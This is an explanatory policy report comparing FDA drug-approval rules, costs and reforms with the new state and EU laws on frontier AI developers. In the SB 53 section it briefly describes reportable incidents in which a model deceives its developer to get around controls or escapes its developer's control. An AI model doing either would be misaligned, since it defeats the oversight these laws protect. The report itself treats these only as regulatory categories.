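About four in ten drugs that reach phase 3 never get approved, even though they looked promising in phase 2. Some fail for commercial reasons, but the figure suggests that a rule letting companies sell drugs after phase 2 would put many useless ones on the market.

### What the trials cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of a new drug is $2.6 billion. It comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, who surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. They calculated it in 2013 dollars as follows:

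1. On average, phase 1 cost $25.3 million, phase 2 cost $58.6 million and phase 3 cost $255.4 million for each drug that entered it.
2. Only 59.5% of drugs reached phase 2 and 21.1% reached phase 3, so the average drug entering human trials cost $114 million.
3. Only 11.83% won approval. Dividing $114 million by that share gives $965 million of trials for each approved drug, including the failures.
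4. Laboratory and animal research added $430 million, for a total of $1,395 million.
5. Investors wait years for any income. At a cost of capital of 10.5% a year, the total by the date of approval is $2,558 million.

Wouters and his colleagues estimated a much lower average of $1,559 million, with a median of $1,142 million, in 2018 dollars. DiMasi's average is about $2.8 billion in the same dollars. Wouters's team used the accounts that companies file with American financial regulators, which anyone can check. DiMasi's data are confidential, and drug companies partly fund his research centre.

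The companies studied also differ. DiMasi surveyed large multinationals, whereas Wouters's team used public accounts, in which small firms are overrepresented because large ones seldom report spending on individual drugs. The team found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018.

Much of the remaining gap comes from two assumptions. Wouters's team used a higher success rate, 13.8% instead of 11.83%, so their estimate included the cost of fewer failures per approved drug. Their average rises to $2.06 billion with the rates from an industry-linked study, which put success at 9.6%. They also counted only the early research that companies reported for each drug. If early research made up as large a share of the total as DiMasi assumed, their average would be $2.1 billion. It would reach $2.6 billion if they applied the same assumption to drugs that companies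 bought partway through development, but the purchase price of those drugs probably already covers some of the early research.

The figures from Wouters's team include a correction made in 2022. The team originally reported an average of $1,336 million, using a success rate of 35.1% for drugs entering phase 2. Changing the rate to 21.0% raised the average by 17%.

More recent studies have produced lower estimates. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated $879 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) examined 38 drugs approved in 2019 and found an average of $1.31 billion but a median of $708 million, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. The table gives averages in millions of dollars and shows how failures and waiting multiply a company's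 cost per successful drug.

| Study | One drug | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues (2013 dollars) | 339, human trials only | 1,395 | 2,558 |
| Wouters and colleagues (2018 dollars) | 374 | 1,032 | 1,559 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues (2018 dollars) | 173 | 516 | 879 |

None of these figures isolates the cost of regulation. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, reviewed studies in which human trials account for 50–58% of the total. Companies would run some of these trials even if no law required them, because doctors and insurers want evidence. Estimating the cost of the law itself therefore requires estimating what companies would have done without it.

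### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to do that in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Between 1951 and 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Between 1963 and 1970, the average was only 16.1. Peltzman used the years before the amendments to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

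A fall in the number of new drugs would do no harm if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped once doctors gained experience with them, but they hardly did. He concluded that the amendments saved patients at most $100–150 million a year on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that, but cost them $300–400 million in lost benefits from new drugs and another $50 million in higher prices. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

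FDA officials and Senator Gaylord Nelson attacked these findings at hearings in 1973. The FDA pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier fall. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman replied that the FDA's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change.

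Nelson's better objection was that sales do not prove a drug works. Doctors choose the drugs, patients pay for them, and neither can easily tell whether a patient would have recovered without the drug. The FDA's review found almost a third of older products ineffective, which supports Nelson, but it included many combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman left out of his main analysis.

Peltzman's own data are also more favorable to the law than his conclusions were. He checked new drugs against the American Medical Association's evaluations and counted those that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper drug. Of the drugs the association had evaluated, 16 of the 80 from 1960–62 were in this group, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. He dismissed the difference because one that large had about a 7% probability of arising by chance, and because he estimated that little money was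 wasted on such drugs.

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist and pointed to the work of William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had compared the United States with Britain. The United States had introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's model gave a fall of 66% for 1966–71. Wardell judged that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs early than it had lost through side effects.

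The FDA took Wardell more seriously, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag. Seidman reports that the agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one official who could block them distrusted the companies. But the FDA's slowness also protected American patients from practolol, one of the heart drugs that critics had mentioned. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar their abdomens, and its British maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

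Peltzman's evidence shows that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, probably by a lot. His estimate of the net loss is much less reliable because it treats sales as a measure of medical value and, as he acknowledged, does not properly account for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs.

More recently, the economist Casey Mulligan found in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Manufacturers had still tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of people in randomised trials, so the case supports faster decisions more than dropping the requirement to prove effectiveness.

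### Fees and deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies with finished trials waited over two years for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and hire more staff with the money. In return, the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would act on applications. It now aims to review 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications, for drugs that would be a significant improvement, within six. For most new drugs, these periods begin two months after the company applies. The FDA can meet a target by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence.

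The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year. If a drug has tied up $2,558 million of investors' money at 10.5% a year, each month of delay costs about $21 million, so the fee is worth paying if it saves a week. Unlike the hourly fees that nuclear regulators charge, it does not increase when a review is slow.

Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But the FDA's review is a small part of the time between the first human trial and approval. In the data from DiMasi and colleagues, it took 16 of the 97 months.

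Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews were worth $14–31 billion to patients and companies together, equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life at $100,000 a year. They estimated that even if the faster reviews had caused all the harm from drugs submitted under the fee system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, the loss would have been about 56,000 years of life.

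The gain therefore looks at least 2.5 times as large as the loss, but the two figures measure different things. The loss is an estimate of actual harm to patients, though it excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market. The gain is a sum of money, partly company profits, converted into years of life, and like Peltzman's estimate it uses sales to measure what drugs are worth. The conclusion that faster reviews did more good than harm is still plausible, because the loss figure of 56,000 was meant to be an extreme upper limit.

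Review deadlines may also lead to safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

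Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data and said a corrected version showed no significant difference. Carpenter's team revised its figures but stood by the overall finding. If the team is right, reviewers facing a deadline sometimes approve a drug when they should have asked more questions. That is compatible with Philipson's result, because extra staff can speed up reviews on average while a deadline still rushes the hardest ones. The NRC's new 18-month limit on reactor licensing could put its reviewers under the same pressure.

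### How much proof to require

A useless drug can pass a trial by luck if the patients taking it happen to do better than the rest. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance of this in each trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue that the limit should depend on how much patients lose when a useless drug is approved and when an effective one is rejected. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to look for the limit that would minimise expected harm to patients.

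"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" concluded that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the FDA should accept a 23.9–27.8% chance of approving an ineffective drug, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it recommended a limit of 1.2–1.5%, stricter than current practice.

A looser limit also allows smaller trials. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients to keep false approvals to 2.5% and have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. For the same chance of detection, it would need about 360 patients with a limit of 25% and about 1,190 with a limit of 1.2%. Smaller trials cost less and usually finish sooner, which matters a great deal to people with pancreatic cancer.

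But at 25%, one in four useless drugs would pass. Patients would pay for drugs that do nothing, and a useless drug that becomes the standard treatment can make it harder to recruit patients for trials of a better one. The calculation is based on the burden of disease, so it leaves out this spending. It also depends on how many of the drugs that companies test work, and a lower standard might encourage companies to test worse ones. The case for varying the standard is strong, but these percentages depend too much on the model to be written into law.

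### Why companies avoid early-stage cancer

Strict standards of proof also affect which drugs companies develop. To show that a cancer drug extends life, researchers have to wait until enough patients in the comparison group have died. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare a three-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread with an 18-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had not.

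Companies usually apply for a patent before human trials begin, and the patent expires 20 years after the application. If a company applied on the first day of the trial, the three-year trial would leave 17 years of protected sales, while the 18-year trial would leave two. American law can restore up to five years of lost patent time, which would extend the two years to seven. If each drug earned $100 million a year until its patent expired, then at a discount rate of 10.5% those earnings would be worth about $580 million at the start of the three-year trial and $80 million at the start of the 18-year trial, including the five restored years.

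As this predicts, Budish and his colleagues found that companies ran fewer trials for cancers that patients survive longer. The gap was larger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life as a result.

Researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. The FDA has long accepted measurements from blood and bone marrow as surrogate endpoints for leukaemia and other blood cancers, and companies did not neglect patients with these cancers who were expected to live longer. All six cancer-prevention drugs that the FDA had approved relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

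The 890,000 figure is a rough projection because it assumes that more research on early-stage cancers would have been as productive as research on blood cancers was. Surrogates help only if they predict the real outcome. A drug can shrink a tumour without extending the patient's life, and a company that relies on a bad surrogate may develop ineffective drugs faster.

### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

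The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from AIDS patients, as a formal route for approving drugs on surrogate endpoints. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company usually has to run another trial after approval to confirm that benefit.

Accelerated approval has worked well for some drugs, such as HIV drugs that reduced the amount of virus in the blood and did keep patients alive. The record in cancer is more mixed. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approved uses with more than five years of follow-up. Later trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of them, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate.

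The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, the American company Biogen, ran two identical phase 3 trials with about 3,300 patients in total. Biogen stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail, and its shares fell 29% in a day.

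Seven months later Biogen announced that a larger set of data had given different results. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, high-dose patients had done slightly worse than the placebo group. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of high-dose patients. Most had no symptoms, but some cases were serious.

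In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval on a different basis, that the drug reduced amyloid, a surrogate it had not asked the advisers to consider. Biogen's shares rose 38% that day, and three of the advisers then resigned.

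Biogen set the price of aducanumab at $56,000 a year. If 500,000 patients had taken the drug, it would have cost $28 billion a year, most of it paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare raised its standard monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 and attributed about half of the increase to the drug's possible cost. Biogen halved the price in January 2022, but that April Medicare decided to pay only for patients in clinical trials. Many hospitals had already declined to use the drug, and its sales in 2021 were $3 million.

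The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, saying it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments. The trial will therefore not establish whether the drug worked.

Defenders of the approval have two reasonable arguments. Alzheimer's is fatal and no existing drug slowed it, so the reasoning of Isakov and his colleagues supports accepting weaker evidence than usual. Amyloid also turned out to be a better surrogate than many critics expected. In 2022 a large trial of a similar antibody, lecanemab, found that patients declined 27% less than those on a placebo, and the FDA gave the drug full approval in 2023. However, the benefit was only 0.45 points on the same scale, and some specialists doubt that patients or their families would notice it.

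Lecanemab's results do not justify the way the FDA approved aducanumab. The agency could have required a third trial before approval, as some advisers wanted. Instead, it left Medicare to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and the approval was worth little to Biogen because insurers would not pay for the drug.

### The 2022 reform

Aducanumab was one of several cases in which a confirmatory trial came too late or not at all. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker fought to keep selling the drug, and the FDA did not withdraw it until April 2023. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 accelerated approvals still lacked completed confirmatory trials, and 34% of these had at least one trial past its original completion date.

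Companies have little reason to hurry. A trial costs them money, and if it fails they lose a drug they are already selling. In December 2022 Congress changed this in several ways:

- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- It must set the conditions for the trial, which can include a target for enrolment and a completion date, by the time of approval.
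- The company must report its progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now an offence.
- The FDA can withdraw an approval through a faster procedure.

The first change is probably the most useful. Patients who can already get a drug from their doctor are reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so a trial that has enrolled most of its patients before approval is much more likely to finish. The requirement is harder on small companies, which may need income from the drug to pay for the trial. Few drugs approved since the reform have reached the deadlines for their confirmatory trials, so it is too early to tell how many more companies will finish on time.

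### Faster routes since 2025

Marty Makary, who ran the FDA from 2025 until May 2026, introduced several ways to approve drugs faster. In November 2025 he and Vinay Prasad, another senior official, described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to patients with very rare genetic diseases. These diseases may have too few patients for an ordinary trial, so the FDA would consider whether the treatment corrects the known cause and whether the first few patients improve.

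In February 2026 Makary and Prasad announced that one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials, would normally be enough for any new drug. If each trial has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a useless drug, two independent trials have a 1 in 1,600 chance of both passing it. The practical change is smaller, because the FDA already approved many cancer and rare-disease drugs on a single trial. A large, well-run trial can also be more informative than two small ones. But the second trial was valuable in the case of aducanumab, because Biogen's successful trial would have looked much more convincing on its own.

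Makary's most controversial scheme was the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which he launched in June 2025. It was meant to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for products that served national priorities, such as lower prices or manufacturing in the United States. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Voucher holders could submit data in stages and had more contact with reviewers. A council of specialists from different parts of the agency considered each drug.

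Saving nine months would be worth about $200 million to investors in a drug that had cost as much as DiMasi's average. An older kind of voucher, which shortens a review by about four months and can be sold to another company, typically sells for $100 million or more, a similar value for the time saved. Makary's vouchers could not be sold, so a company benefited only if its own drug was ready.

By March 2026 the FDA had approved four products under the scheme, all within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). They varied a great deal in how much a quick decision helped patients:

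- The first, which the FDA approved on 9 December 2025, was Augmentin XR, an antibiotic it had originally approved in 2002.
- A higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy was also a new version of an existing product.
- A combination of two Johnson & Johnson drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had reduced the risk of death by 54% in a phase 3 trial.
- Boehringer Ingelheim's lung cancer drug Hernexeos won approval for previously untreated patients six weeks after the company applied.

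The myeloma combination is the best argument for the scheme, because the evidence was strong and a normal review would have kept patients waiting for months. Hernexeos is a harder case, because the FDA combined a very short review with a surrogate endpoint, tumour response. BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program* (2026) reports that tumours responded in 76% of untreated patients in an early-stage trial. Hernexeos received accelerated approval, so Boehringer must still show in another study that patients benefit.

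A voucher guaranteed neither speed nor approval. The FDA took four months to reject bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, and analysts at BMO Capital Markets told investors that the decision reflected badly on the whole scheme. The rejection is some evidence that reviewers could still reject a drug with a voucher.

Critics mainly objected to who was making the decisions. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the FDA's political leaders were approving drugs almost entirely by themselves. Kinnari Patel, who runs the RTW Institute, a think tank, liked the idea of one- to two-month reviews but said companies could not tell how the commissioner's office chose the winners. At a public hearing, companies suggested improvements to the scheme and several other speakers criticised it, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving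 FDA’s CNPV program*.

The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left. Angus Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported on 12 November that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme, although the health department says it is continuing. The FDA also appears to have stopped publishing the letters explaining why it rejected a drug. Investors had used those letters to check companies' accounts of a rejection, and other developers could learn from them what evidence the agency wanted.

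Nobody can know yet whether the faster reviews are safe, because the drugs have been on sale for their new uses for a year at most and serious side effects can take much longer to appear. The scheme was also of limited use to a company deciding whether to begin a trial, because trials take years and this route to faster approval appears to have lasted less than a year.

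## The first laws on frontier AI

A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. No American state requires as much of an AI developer. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted narrower laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Developers still decide for themselves when to release a model.

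### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications) and over $100 million to train. The first of these tests is a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a law treats an AI model as covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that replaced it, SB 1047 would have imposed these duties:

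- Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.
- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards.
- The developer had to hire an outside auditor.
- Operators of large computing centres had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

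If a model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The shutdown duty was a particular problem for companies that release open models, because they publish a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Late amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

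*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against SB 1047 by technology companies, which said the bill would kill innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

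In a statement from his California Senate office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint was reasonable, because if small models are dangerous, the law should cover more developers, whereas the concern about innovation calls for lighter duties. The next bill imposed lighter duties and still covered only the largest models.

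### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted some of their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

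The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to do the following:

- Publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons.
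- Publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

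SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk for models. Developers can publish the summary when they release the model, so the law imposes no waiting period. For investors, this is the most important difference from reactor licensing or drug approval.

The committee records that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators removed the bill's requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53. Several industry associations opposed it or demanded changes, although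 some may not have had time to respond to the last amendments.

Another late change limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and by then it may be too late to stop the thief from copying or using the model. The main incident that must be reported even without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Boeing's 2012 simulator test harmed nobody, but it was an early warning of the 737 MAX crashes, and a reporting system that leaves out most near misses will lose many such warnings.

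Requiring developers to follow their published frameworks also has a drawback. It lets the state enforce promises that were voluntary, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague. Public criticism and the duty to explain changes may discourage vagueness, but neither sets a minimum standard.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to use appropriate safeguards and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Theft of a model's weights could count as a reportable incident even if nobody had been hurt.

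Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. The article also reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies the same month to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

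The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced most of the RAISE Act with California's wording. They removed the ban on risky releases and the requirement to keep detailed test records, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The new text from the New York State Senate takes effect in January 2027 and is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running it. The office can also add its own reporting requirements. However, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the RAISE Act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

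Illinois requires the outside audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Large developers must register and pay fees from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The Act applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, although the National Law Review also gives it as the start date for incident reports and whistleblower protections.

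| Measure | Bans unreasonably risky releases? | Requires outside audits? | Normal deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty (first violation / later ones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | 10% / 30% of computing cost |
| SB 53 | No | No | 15 days | $1 million / $1 million |
| RAISE, as first passed | Yes | No | 72 hours | $10 million / $30 million |
| RAISE, as amended | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million / $3 million |
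| SB 315 | No | Yes, from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million / $3 million |

Audits were still contentious among some industry groups when the Illinois bill passed, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. But OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, endorsed the bill.

The Illinois audit has some good safeguards. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, may see unredacted documents, and cannot be paid according to the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor only checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and followed its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next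 year, though an outside auditor is still more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

To avoid duplicate work, SB 315 also allows a developer to comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if Congress passes one that includes comparable audits.

### Which developers the thresholds cover

A chip that in practice performs 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A company with 50,000 such chips could do it in about two months. That is roughly 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour.

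If the price halved, the same training would cost $70 million. That is below the $100 million cost limit in SB 1047, so the bill would not have covered the model. The newer laws have no such limit, so more developers will cross the compute threshold as chips get cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have crossed it so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The $500 million revenue threshold keeps the heaviest duties off smaller companies.

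The table applies the two thresholds to some hypothetical companies.

| Company | Treatment under the three state laws |
|---|---|
| A bank with revenue of $50 billion that uses another company's model | Not covered, because it has not trained a frontier model |
| A start-up that adapts an open frontier model with little computing of its own | Probably not covered, because its own computing is far below 10^26 operations |
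| A company with revenue of $2 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations | Not covered |
| A developer with revenue of $100 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Lighter duties: a short report on each new model, incident reports and honesty about risk |
| The same developer, owned by a company with revenue of $5 billion | All duties, because affiliates' revenue counts |

A company with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and use it only internally. Oddly, it would not need a safety framework, because it has no revenue, or a report on the model, because it has not released it. It would still have to report critical incidents, but New York's and Illinois's civil penalties for failing to report them apply only to large frontier developers.

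Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford a compliance team, but not of how dangerous the company's models are. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can enact them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Leaving these changes to legislators gives investors more warning but makes it harder for the law to keep up with the technology.

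### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should apply to a company because of its size or spending, rather than because one of its models crosses a technical threshold. Their example is a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

They begin with training compute, which is a weak measure of danger. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has more computing power while answering, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that power. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

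Training compute is also hard to count. A law has to specify whether to include the computing used to generate training data with models, to run training that fails and restarts, and to continue training a model after release. States could settle these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or dozens of small models might work together on something none could do alone. A law that covers the whole company can deal with its security, staff and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose risks depend on how they operate day to day. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on individual products because a medicine does not usually become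 more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that applying the law only to models that show dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. They think the most important task for now is to give officials and the public better information about the risks. Their argument also answers part of Newsom's demand for better evidence, since regulators will learn little by waiting if developers do not have to tell them anything.

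Spending is an imperfect measure too. A company might spend far less than $1 billion and still copy much of a larger model's ability by training a small model on its answers, a method called distillation. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended law dropped this. Developers could also dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research, and a regulator may find it hard to check a foreign company's accounts. An open model can also stay in use after its developer has cut its spending or closed.

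Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models still have a role. The state laws already regulate both models and companies, with a compute threshold for models, a revenue threshold for companies, and duties that extend to security and internal use. Their main gap is that they miss rich companies without revenue. Adding a spending test alongside the revenue test would cover these companies and place no new burden on small start-ups.

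### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers more developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. The company in the table with a model of 9 × 10^25 operations would have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but the three American states' laws would not cover it.

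The EU has no revenue threshold for these duties, but its compute threshold is more flexible. The European Commission can also consider a model's abilities, its training data and how many people use it, and a panel of scientists can alert officials to a dangerous model below the threshold. This flexibility partly answers Newsom's objection about small models, but makes it harder for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply.

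Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in another way. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have let developers satisfy part of the state's rules by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

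European fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

The EU has been less successful with its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the detailed technical standards that companies were meant to use to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of its "digital omnibus" package. Under the proposal, they would start by December 2027 for most high-risk uses and by August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

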